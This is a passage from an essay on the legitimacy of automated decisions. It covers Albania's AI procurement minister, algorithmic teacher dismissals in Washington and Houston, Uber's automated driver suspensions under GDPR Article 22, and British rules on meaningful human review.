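Stone and Mittelstadt also look for a positive answer in theories of why a state may rule, but conclude that these theories fit automated systems poorly. Diella's case suggests that one reason is the limited reach of consent, since taxpayers, unlike bidding firms, cannot choose whether to take part. Democratic authorisation looks more promising because Albanians elected Rama's government, but he won the 2025 election by promising membership of the European Union by 2030 and announced the virtual minister afterwards. A vote for a government does not obviously authorise every tool it later adopts, though nobody expects a separate vote on each one.

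Some philosophers reject the distinction behind the warning. Richard Arneson holds that people have a right to political power only so far as their having it produces better results than the alternatives. Raz's account also ties legitimate authority closely to how well people would act under it. If they are right, a system that reliably chose better tenders would have a serious claim to choose them, which would answer Estlund's question. But "better" would have to cover all the results. A system that saved 5% on roads but led officials to believe that nobody needs to understand a contract might not be better overall.

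A newer argument is that the standards for human rulers apply less strongly when the ruler is not human. People have good reasons to distrust government by the best informed, which philosophers call epistocracy. Experts may favour their own class, enjoy their power and refuse to give it up, and choosing them as rulers ranks some citizens above others. In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, the philosopher Sean Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply if an AI rules. A program would have no relatives to favour, and making it the ruler would not rank any citizen above another.

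Equality here supports the machine, whereas Brennan-Marquez and Henderson used it to argue for human judges. The objection here is to some citizens ruling over others, which a machine might avoid. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argued that those who judge should be open to judgement themselves, which a machine cannot be.

The argument's premise is weak in practice because it requires an AI that no group of people controls. Diella belongs to an agency that answers to the prime minister, so standards designed to restrain human rulers apply fully to whoever can change Diella's instructions. Some standards also protect the governed, whatever the ruler's motives. A firm that loses a contract because of a misread document needs a hearing just as much when the mistake was innocent.

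Donahue objects to rule by AI because, like every form of epistocracy, it would deny a people adequate opportunity to build up a record of moral achievement together. This objection hardly matters for a printer paper tender, since routine purchases add little to such a record. It is much more serious for decisions about what a country should build, and for whom.

### Whom a losing bidder would obey

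Suppose two firms bid to supply ambulances. The system ranks the first above the second, an official signs, and both firms receive a letter with Diella's face on it. The second firm must accept the result, and the health ministry must pay the first. On the court's principles, the firm and the ministry would be obeying the public body legally entitled to award the contract. If no such body had made a decision, Diella's stamp could not give the award legal authority.

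The official's position is different. If she follows the ranking because the system has a better record than she does, she issues the decision for the public body, but the system has made the choice. Under the court's rule she remains responsible for the award, even though the judgement was not hers and she had good reason not to examine it closely. If the system froze the tender by itself after a complaint, there would be no order for anyone to obey or disobey.

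The ranking in turn depends on criteria that somebody set. Suppose an employee of the agency adds a requirement that only one firm's ambulances meet. The system applies it, the official defers to the system and the second firm accepts the letter. The official and the firm are then doing what the employee wanted without knowing it. Prosecutors accuse AKSHI's former managers of similarly using unlawful criteria to favour companies in ordinary tenders. Lazar's publicity requirement would rule this out, because the public could not discover who was really exercising the power.

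Raz's argument for deferring to the system therefore conflicts with the court's demand for supervision, at least if supervising means deciding each tender again, because an official who did that would lose the system's advantage. She could still correct clear mistakes, while other people published the criteria, recorded every change to them and re-examined a random sample of awards. Those people would need to be independent of the agency that runs the system, and bidders who appealed to them would need to be safe from threats.

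## Teachers judged by a computed score in Washington and Houston

Around 2010, the school districts of Washington and Houston began using computed scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. A teacher's score could depend heavily on how much her pupils improved in standardised tests. Teachers objected that the scores were often wrong and that nobody could check them. Some philosophers think correcting those faults would be enough to respect the teachers, while others think respect requires a person to decide whom to dismiss.

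### How the scores worked

Washington's system, called IMPACT, combined several measures, including observers' ratings of a teacher's lessons. The Hechinger Report's *Accountable to whom?* explains that for general teachers of grades four to eight, whose pupils are roughly 9 to 14 years old, half the score came from a value-added measure. This is an estimate of how much the teacher herself contributed to her pupils' progress. In outline, the calculation has three steps:

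1. Use each pupil's earlier test results to predict how well that pupil would do this year with an average teacher.
2. Subtract the prediction from the pupil's actual result.
3. Average the differences across the class and attribute that average to the teacher.

Houston licensed a value-added program called EVAAS from the software company SAS. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the program compared a class's average progress with the state average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far chance might have moved it, to produce an index with five bands. A score below −2 was rated "well below" average, the lowest rating, and a score from −2 to −1 was rated "below".

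If a class fell 3 points short of the state average and the standard error was 1.4, the teacher's index would be −2.1 and she would get the lowest rating. With a standard error of 1.6, the same shortfall would give her an index of −1.9 and a better rating.

In *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham report that Washington fired teachers with roughly the lowest 2% of IMPACT scores in 2010 and the lowest 5% in 2011. Most teachers had no value-added score because they did not teach the tested subjects and years. Of the 165 teachers dismissed in an early round, only 26 were in the group for whom test results made up half the IMPACT score. Houston relied on value-added scores more openly. It defined an effective teacher by her score and in 2012 aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

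### A dismissal in Washington

Sarah Wysocki taught fifth grade in Washington. Observers rated her lessons highly, and according to the Education Writers Association's *One Teacher Feels Impact of ‘Value-Added’ Evaluations*, her assistant principal had urged her to share her methods with colleagues. But her value-added score was low, and the district fired her.

*When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense* (Loewus, 2012) reports that more than half of Wysocki's pupils had come from a school under investigation because its test papers had an unusual number of erasures, which can be a sign that staff corrected the answers. Wysocki said that some pupils with "advanced" results from the year before had arrived with no reading skills.

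Falsely high test results in one year lower the next teacher's score. Suppose 13 of 25 pupils arrive with results that are 10 points too high, and the whole class then makes average progress. On a simple measure of growth, the class will seem to have fallen short by 130 points, or an average of 5.2 per pupil. With a standard error of 2, the teacher would score −2.6 on Houston's index and receive the lowest rating.

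Wysocki appealed and lost. Jason Kamras, who had created IMPACT, said such a gap between observations and test scores was "quite rare" but did not necessarily mean anything had gone wrong. He was right in general, since lessons can impress an observer without teaching the pupils much. But the erasures gave the district a specific explanation to check, and the rarity of the gap was another reason to check it.

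Scores can also be unstable even when nobody cheats on the tests. Rubel and colleagues cite a statement by the American Statistical Association that, in most studies, teachers account for about 1% to 14% of the variation in pupils' test results. A value-added model must therefore isolate a small effect from much larger ones, and the association warns that the standard errors are large even with several years of data. A teacher's ranking can change a lot even if her teaching does not. Using pupils' earlier results to predict their scores accounts for some of the effects of poverty, but not for a family losing its home halfway through the year.

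Ujifusa (2014), in *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores*, reports that a contractor's miscalculations gave 44 of 440 Washington teachers the wrong rating for 2012–13. Half of the wrong ratings were too high and half were too low. One teacher was fired as a result, and the district said it was trying to reverse the dismissal.

### What the Houston court decided

A group of Houston teachers and their union sued the district in 2014. Texas law gave a teacher facing dismissal a hearing where she could present evidence and question witnesses, but she had no way to check her score. SAS kept its formula secret even from the district, and the district did not audit the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores despite having far more access than a teacher would get. If someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay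 for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change everyone else's score.

Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled on 4 May 2017. He relied on an earlier case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers for drug use after their urine samples were destroyed. An appeal court had held that the controllers were entitled to run their own tests, and Smith thought teachers were similarly entitled to test their scores. He did not think SAS had to publish its formula. He wrote that if a public body bases employment decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

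The ruling let the teachers' claim about fair procedure go forward without finally deciding whether the district had violated their rights. Smith rejected their other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. One of the teachers' own experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

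The district settled that October and agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the national teachers' union AFT, says the district promised not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge. Under those terms, Houston could presumably dismiss teachers over a score again if they could check it.

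### What a teacher could reasonably endorse

Washington's miscalculations raised as many ratings as they lowered, and they may not have disadvantaged any particular group. Rubel and colleagues argue that the district still wrongs a teacher if it dismisses her through a system she could not reasonably endorse. Losing her job harms her, but that alone does not show that she was wronged, because schools may dismiss bad teachers.

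This test draws on Kant and two later philosophers, John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. People have values of their own and can also accept fair terms for living with others. Respecting them means treating them only in ways they could endorse on one of those grounds. Because the test is what people could "reasonably" endorse, a bad teacher cannot veto an evaluation just because she would fail it. Teachers value education, so they can accept a fair method of finding colleagues who do not provide it.

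Rubel and colleagues use four criteria to decide whether people could endorse a system:

- Reliability is whether the system is consistently accurate.
- Responsibility is whether it judges people only on what they can and should answer for. A teacher should not lose her job because her classroom has no air conditioning, even if she could have repaired it herself.
- Stakes are what people stand to lose. Teachers might welcome a crude score as private feedback and still object to being fired over it.
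- Relative burden is whether the system is harder on some people for arbitrary or unjustifiable reasons, or adds to a disadvantage they already have.

They conclude that the scores in both cities fail. Their evidence is weakest on the criterion of relative burden. IMPACT identified fewer "high performing" teachers in Washington's poorest ward than in its richest, which could mean that the measure was biased or that the richer schools attracted better teachers. But their conclusion does not depend on this criterion, because the scores did badly on the others.

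An accurate score would not necessarily remove the wrong. A district could measure exactly how much a class had learned and still penalise the teacher for the heat. But if the score captured only the teacher's own contribution, did not burden some teachers unfairly, and came with an explanation that let her check it, she would have little left to object to on these criteria, even if she lost her job because of it. Rubel and colleagues locate the wrong in faults that a better system might not have.

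A district also has to judge its teachers somehow. Rubel and colleagues accept that it can be unreasonable to reject an arrangement if the alternatives would burden other people at least as much. Bad teachers burden their pupils, and principals also misjudge teachers. So the inaccuracy of value-added scores does not settle whether a district may use them. Rubel and colleagues have a more convincing argument against Houston's refusal to let teachers check and correct their scores, because pupils gain nothing when a school fires the wrong teacher.

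### Someone to bear the moral weight

Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade people's dignity even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion as human experts, so an accurate and explained score would not satisfy her. She writes mainly about judges and doctors, whose roles give them duties to particular people. She says recognition respect requires a moral agent to "bear the moral weight" of a decision by endorsing it for the person it affects while aware of what it will do to their life. Someone who merely passes on a machine's output has not done this. Meeting her requirement takes a person, whereas a well-designed procedure might meet Waldron's demand that a court hear people's own view of their case.

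Susienka thinks outsourcing these judgements also harms the people who outsource them. A principal who has to tell a good teacher that she has lost her job has reason to wonder whether the rule is sensible, and may stop wondering when the task is only to forward a score. Susienka fears that people who stop making such judgements will lose both the ability to make them and their sense of responsibility for their society. This is partly a prediction about how officials will behave, and she supports it mostly with philosophical argument, drawing on John Dewey's account of democracy.

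Her argument seems to extend to principals, who have duties to their staff, although she thinks decisions about liberty, health and relationships are the most likely to need protection. She would let public debate settle which decisions to protect. She accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer one.

She overstates one of her supporting claims, the objection that AI judges people by statistics about others who resemble them in limited ways. That describes COMPAS fairly well, but a value-added score starts from the results of the teacher's own pupils, and an experienced principal also judges a teacher by comparing that teacher with others.

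It is also unclear how much a teacher gains when someone bears the weight of dismissing her. Most teachers would presumably prefer a correct decision from a machine to a wrong one from a principal who lost sleep over it. Susienka can reply that the comparison is between equally correct decisions, and in that case the machine's decision plausibly does lack something. But a district still wouldn't know how much accuracy to give up for the sake of a human decision.

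The argument from empathy applies even when an automated office is quick and accurate, because someone who is losing her career may still have nobody to listen to her. Smith quoted the US Supreme Court's view that fair procedure is meant both to reduce mistakes and to make people feel that the government has treated them fairly. Better software can reduce mistakes, but it may do little to make people feel fairly treated.

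A district could let a computer decide and use the time saved to have someone meet each teacher and listen. Susienka would object that the listener had not made the judgement. A more practical worry is that teachers could get sympathy instead of a remedy. A kind official in Houston could have listened to a teacher for an hour without being able to get her score recalculated.

### Freedom from a principal's favour

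Decisions by people can also be retaliatory, which is worse than impersonal. Education Week (2009) describes a Washington teacher who said her principal had let her go for complaining to the head of the school system that requests for building repairs had been ignored.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated government can make people freer and more equal by removing this kind of power. They start from the republican theory of freedom, whose best-known defender is Philip Pettit. A slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master can interfere whenever he likes. Pettit calls this domination, which means living under someone's uncontrolled power whether or not they use it. A teacher whose job depends on her principal's discretion has to be careful about mentioning the repairs, even if the principal is fair.

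A program has no will, so it cannot dominate anyone in this sense, and nobody needs to flatter it. Sparks and Jayaram add that official discretion places some people above others, whereas a computer is nobody's social superior. Susienka counts the absence of a person as a failure of respect, but Sparks and Jayaram think it improves the teacher's standing.

Sparks and Jayaram argue that general rules are better than case-by-case decisions, even if the power has only moved to whoever designs the system, because people can know where they stand and plan their lives. They accept that full freedom from domination also requires that officials who answer to the public adopt the system, that the people it affects can contest its decisions, and that it uses only factors everyone could accept as relevant. A bank's private lending program would not meet these requirements.

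Houston's system mostly failed too. The school board chose to use the scores, but nobody on the board could see how SAS had calculated them. Teachers could not contest their scores effectively, and because the formula was secret, they did not really know how they were being judged. The system did keep one benefit, which was that an engineer at SAS would not have known which teachers had complained about repairs and so could not have held it against them.

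The district also kept the power to decide how many low scorers should leave and how much the scores counted, which was half of a teacher's appraisal until 2014 and 30% the year after. Boston Review (2024) discusses an argument by Simons that such design choices can promote political equality if institutions have to make them deliberately. That seems unlikely when institutions make these choices in private. In August 2023 a county judge temporarily halted a later evaluation system in Houston after a lawsuit over its allegedly unclear criteria. The union's president accused the superintendent of shutting out teachers and parents, according to Community Impact's *Harris County judge issues temporary order halting Houston ISD evaluation system* (2023).

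A teacher also needs more than freedom from domination. If she loses her job because of a typing error, no one has imposed their will on her, but she has still lost it for no good reason.

Sparks and Jayaram themselves admit some unease about automated rule. People can blame and resent an official, who may feel it, so each side is vulnerable to the other. It makes no sense to resent a program. People can blame its designers, but designers who are far from the decision can more easily say they did not foresee it. Wysocki at least knew that Kamras stood behind her final evaluation.

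### If the principal decides

A school could keep the score but have the principal decide whom to dismiss. For Rubel and colleagues, this helps if the principal can allow for things the teacher is not responsible for, such as another school's erasures. The principal's own judgement would also have to pass their test. The arrangement would not help if the score shaped everything else the principal wrote. The Houston teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align their lesson ratings with the value-added scores. The district denied it, and Smith left the question open. If the allegation was true, the score counted twice, directly and through the supervisors' ratings.

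Susienka holds that the principal must make the judgement herself, and that a signature alone would be only a nominal review. She doubts that principals would overrule a machine very often, and she quotes Karen Yeung's warning that they can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. Houston evaluated its principals partly on whether the district removed enough low-scoring teachers, so a principal who kept one risked a worse appraisal. The school would have to drop such targets before the decision could be the principal's own. The argument from empathy requires only that somebody, not necessarily the principal, meet the teacher and listen.

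Sparks and Jayaram have reason to see the change as a step backwards, because a teacher would again depend on her principal's favour. They would prefer an automatic decision with an appeal afterwards. They admit that a human appeal brings discretion back, but think it still matters that the initial decision did not depend on anyone's will.

A school could compromise by letting the principal keep a teacher with a low score but not dismiss one with a good score. Wysocki's principal could then have saved her job, and a teacher with a good score could complain about the building without fear of being dismissed. Teachers with low scores would still need the principal to like them in order to keep their jobs.

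## Uber's automatic suspensions and the European rule on decisions without a human

From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software tracked how its European drivers drove and how passengers rated them. It closed drivers' accounts if it flagged possible fraud or if their ratings fell too low. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, which had earlier fined the finance minister over childcare benefits, fined Uber €824,990,000. European law lets a company score its drivers and drop the bad ones, but it generally does not let the company leave that decision to a machine.

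### How the accounts closed

The case began when 171 French drivers went to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The organisation filed a complaint for them in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, France's data protection regulator. The Dutch data protection authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

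Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the software flagged drivers for suspected fraud if they took an unnecessary detour that raised the fare or accepted a trip without meaning to complete it. Flagged drivers were temporarily suspended. Low ratings also led to a suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. "There was no human assessment here," the authority said in a statement quoted in Paganini's *When the Algorithm Fires You* (2026). A detour can be innocent, for example when a passenger asks to stop at a cash machine, but a record of the car's route would not show the request.

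The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these automated decisions. Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* shows why drivers need this information. Brahim Ben Ali, a driver from near Lille, helped organise protests against Uber in 2019, and the company then disconnected him without an explanation. He believed that an algorithm had done it, but he could not rule out that a manager was punishing him for the protests. He would have needed a different argument to challenge an algorithm's decision than a manager's.

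Uber has appealed, calling the fine disproportionate. It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. It also says it stopped the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the removals for low ratings in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). The authority and Uber therefore disagree about whether a person took part in permanent removals.

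Uber adds that few drivers were affected, since it removed only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the fraud suspensions and covers a single year. It may justify a smaller fine, but it is a poor excuse for leaving out human review, because one employee could have reviewed all 126 cases at a rate of about one every three days.

The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%, according to PPC Land (2026). The amount may well change, since close to 40% by value of the fines announced under the same law have been annulled in court or are being contested by companies.

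### What Article 22 forbids

That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The EU Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if the driver never objects.

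Passengers gave the ratings, and somebody at Uber chose the level at which an account would close. Uber's decisions to close accounts could still be solely automated, because nobody had considered whether a particular driver should lose his account.

A decision can still count as solely automated in law even if a person signs off on it. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026) explains that European guidelines count a human review only if the reviewer looks at the data in the particular case and is able and allowed to overturn the result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in 2023, in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that people had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that the reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound (2023). A company that practises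 human-washing, by having people review decisions only nominally, therefore breaks the rule. This is hard to prove because drivers see the same message however long the reviewer spent on their case.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit that the law provides. The GDPR's preamble gives refusing an online credit application and recruiting without any human involvement as examples of decisions with similarly significant effects. A closed Uber account stops a driver from earning, and the authority counted even temporary closures. Uber's point about brief suspensions could help it most here, since a ten-minute lockout is hardly like losing a job. But a lockout that lasts a weekend could cost a driver the week's rent on his car.

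Whether Article 22 applies does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. It would cover the computer's decision to refuse a woman housing benefit after comparing her income with a limit, if no official had looked at her case. Automated choices about which advert someone sees are usually not covered, because they affect the person too little.

The prohibition has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
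- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on the exception for contracts or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In these cases, European law allows a machine to decide and a person to review the case afterwards, if asked. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month, the EU Court of Justice held that the company must explain intelligibly how it used the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

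The authority did not say in its announcement whether Uber claimed an exception. The argument that automatic suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers looks weak, because Uber says people now review suspensions, and it still runs a taxi business. Consent is not much stronger as an argument, since the GDPR requires people to give it freely and a driver who refused might have had to find other work.

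The argument about necessity may not last, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could decide by machine alone even where a human could have made the decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop this change. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, but that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own. The existing rule applies until Parliament and the member states agree on a new one.

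Another part of the proposal could make Article 22 harder to use even if its wording survives. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested the proposal against past cases, including those of Uber drivers. They found that a company could resist a request for personal data by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. A driver often needs that data to show that a machine made the decision.

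### When a score is already the decision

Companies also buy scores from one another, which makes it harder to say who made a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, tells banks how likely a person is to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data behind it and delete any errors. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

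In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low.

The EU court's main concern was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA knew, but it would owe her no explanation because it had made no decision. Houston's teachers faced a similar gap. The school district dismissed teachers over scores it could not explain, and SAS, which could explain the scores, had no part in the dismissals.

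The court did not set a threshold for "strongly". Near-automatic refusal is an easy case. A harder one would be a bank whose staff agree with the score 70% of the time, about as often as American judges followed the Public Safety Assessment. They might have reached most of those decisions anyway. The score's influence depends on how often they would have decided differently without it, and the bank itself may not know that.

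The test also makes a credit agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score counts as a decision at a bank that refuses everybody below a fixed level, but only as information at a bank that reads the whole file. An agency can require careful reading in its contracts, but it can't watch the loan officers. Without the test, though, any company could escape Article 22 by buying its decisions from another one.

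PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025, and that two months later a German court ordered the credit scoring firm SCHUFA to explain individual calculations. Uber produced its own scores, so it could not shift responsibility to a supplier. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that the 2023 Amsterdam rulings also treated Uber's "fraud probability scores" as automated decisions.

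### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

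The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate workers or help decide whether to end their contracts as high-risk, so it would cover a fraud detector like Uber's if the detector had learned from data. The Act might not cover a program that closes every account with an average rating below 4.5 stars, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The driver loses his income either way, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies to both systems.

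Article 14 also requires less than Article 22 in one respect, because it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch could satisfy Article 14, whereas Article 22 requires a gate unless an exception applies. The AI Act does require something like a gate for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces in a crowd. Two people must normally confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

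None of this binds companies yet. The duties for systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and essential services were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### Rules that enforce themselves

A motorist with a badly injured passenger can break the speed limit to reach the hospital and explain himself to a court later. But a suspended Uber driver has to win the argument before he can earn money from Uber again, because the app has stopped offering him trips.

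In his work on the algorithmic city, Lazar calls this kind of power pre-emptive. Most laws punish forbidden acts but leave people able to commit them, whereas software can make those acts impossible. This removes a check on bad rules, because people sometimes expose a rule's faults by breaking it and defending themselves in public. It also removes the discretion of officials, such as a police officer who sees an injured passenger and lets the driver go on.

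Like punishment, Uber's fraud suspensions responded to something a driver had supposedly done, but they took effect before anyone had established that the driver had done it. The closest parallel in criminal law is detention before trial, which normally requires a judge's approval.

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword objects to rules of this kind on moral grounds in *Law, Technology and Society* (2019). When technology makes it impossible to break a rule, people comply because they have no choice, rather than because they think the rule is right or fear a fine. For example, a shopper whose trolley locks its wheels at the edge of the car park does not show honesty by leaving it there. Brownsword thinks a moral community needs members who try to do the right thing for the right reasons, and technology that decides for them leaves less room for that.

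Brownsword's objection does not fit Uber's suspensions very well. The software left drivers free to take detours, so a driver suspended by mistake had already chosen to be honest, and the software failed to detect this. The objection applies more directly to a fare that the app fixes before the trip starts, because the driver then gains nothing by taking a longer route.

But a fixed fare also shows how prevention can be gentler than punishment. Nobody has to accuse the driver of anything, and he does not risk his livelihood over a wrong turn. Few people would miss the freedom to pad a fare, and a taxi driver can still be honest in many other ways, such as returning a phone left on the back seat. Losing the choice matters more when reasonable people dispute the rule, or when it needs exceptions that its makers did not foresee.

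Prevention is gentle only if it does little harm to the people it stops by mistake. A fixed fare costs an honest driver almost nothing, but a closed account can cost him a week's earnings without the trial that a convicted fraudster would have had.

### Whether the person should come first or later

Article 22 is an odd way to prevent mistakes, because it sets no standard of accuracy. Unless an exception applies, it forbids leaving the decision to a program that is right 99% of the time, even if the manager who would decide instead is right only 80% of the time. Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve accuracy more directly.

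The order of events still affects who pays for mistakes. A hypothetical company has 10,000 drivers, of whom 100 cheat. Its software flags 90 of the cheats and 198 (2%) of the 9,900 honest drivers, so about 69% of the flagged drivers are honest. In this example, a human check takes three days and is always right, an honest driver earns €100 a day, and a cheat takes €20 a day from passengers.

| | Suspend first, then check | Check first, then suspend |
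|---|---|---|
| Honest drivers who lose three days' work | 198 | 0 |
| Income they lose | €59,400 | €0 |
| Flagged cheats who keep working for three days | 0 | 90 |
| Money they take from passengers | €0 | €5,400 |

Both procedures end with the same correct decisions, but suspending first costs honest drivers eleven times as much as checking first costs passengers. The two costs would be equal only if each cheating driver took €220 a day. The comparison would also change if the software had flagged drivers for assaulting passengers, because letting them work three more days could do far worse harm than lost income. Suspending first can therefore be reasonable when the danger is serious, but it is hard to justify for padded fares.

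The safeguards attached to the exceptions suggest that Article 22 has a different purpose, to let people contest decisions. If that is all it protects, a later appeal could be enough. The appeal would need to admit new evidence, unlike the South African tribunal, and the driver would need to know what he was accused of and that he could appeal. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. Even a well-informed driver is in a weak position to appeal if he cannot pay his rent until he wins.

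Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, made the more basic objection that a computer should not make decisions with major consequences on its own, and that a human being should have looked at these suspensions first. Her objection would hold even if every flag had been right. It concerns the driver's standing, his claim to have a person decide before he loses his living, and is close to Susienka's view that somebody must bear the moral weight of a decision. A later appeal does much less to meet this claim, because the driver is already out of work by the time anyone considers him as a person, and nobody ever will if he doesn't appeal.

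The wording of Article 22 only partly supports Verdier. People can waive the protection by consenting, which is compatible with an interest in standing, since they can waive many other claims to be treated in a certain way. But a statute or the needs of a contract can also override it, and a rule meant mainly to protect standing would not allow an exception because a company needed to decide quickly. The article reads more like a rule about contesting decisions, with a ban on automated decisions where nobody has shown a good reason to let the machine decide first.

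Newer European law for platform workers comes closer to protecting standing. Kaamel explains that the Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must also give reasons and, in principle, reply in writing within two weeks to a request for review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Britain has moved the other way since 2025, allowing automated decisions on wider grounds if people can get a human review, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

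For permanent removals, the directive's approach seems clearly better, because there are few cases and each driver loses a lot. For urgent suspensions, a company could reasonably let the machine act first if a person then checked every case within hours, without waiting for the driver to complain. The company would also have to pay drivers for work lost to false alarms, since reopening an account does not replace that income. The fine does not compensate drivers either, because it goes to the state. Swissinfo reports that Worker Info Exchange International, a group led by a former Uber driver, has launched a collective action in the Netherlands on behalf of around 240,000 drivers, and that Ben Ali is working on another with about 19,000.

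## British officials who sign what a machine recommends

The Dutch authority fined Uber because no person had considered the suspensions. In Britain, involving a person in a decision can leave the people affected with fewer rights. Suppose a council uses a program to recommend who should get discretionary help with rent. Data protection law gives an applicant four protections if the program refuses her without anyone looking at her case, but none of them if an official considers the case properly and then signs the refusal the program recommended.

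The protections are in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the version of the European regulation that Britain kept after leaving the European Union. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted the article, which has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The article covers decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect that an organisation takes with "no meaningful human involvement". The organisation must tell people about such a decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

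In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), Samiul Huq points out that these protections no longer apply once an official is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influences the outcome. (He is not the Aziz Huq who argued against a general right to a human decision.) An applicant whose case an official has already considered has less need of a right to human intervention. But she has just as much need to know that a program was involved, and a letter signed by an official gives her no reason to ask. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recently reported evidence that people often do not know when AI has played a part in a decision about them, or that they can challenge its use.

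The EU Court of Justice narrowed a similar gap in *SCHUFA* by treating an influential score as itself a decision, but that ruling does not bind British courts. British ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that a particular kind of human role does or does not count as meaningful. The Act already sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions are exempt from the rules on automation if the process gives a person an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result, so the exemption would apparently apply even if an officer could have stepped in but never did.

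### What the regulator counts as involvement

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. It says that the human involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome,
- be able to influence the outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision,
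- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should meet these criteria in every case, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system doesn't count either, because designers finish their work long before anyone applies. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

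The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. According to Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*, it had planned to issue the final version in the summer. But in late November, the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described guidance on automated decision-making as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected before 2027.

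The draft says that a system that only applies a rule somebody has already set is not making a decision of its own. Its example is a business that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. By that reasoning, the computer that refused a woman housing benefit because she was over the income limit may not have made a decision, because the people who set the limit had already made it. But the draft also gives refusing a benefit as an example of a legal effect, so an agency could not safely assume that its program falls outside the rules.

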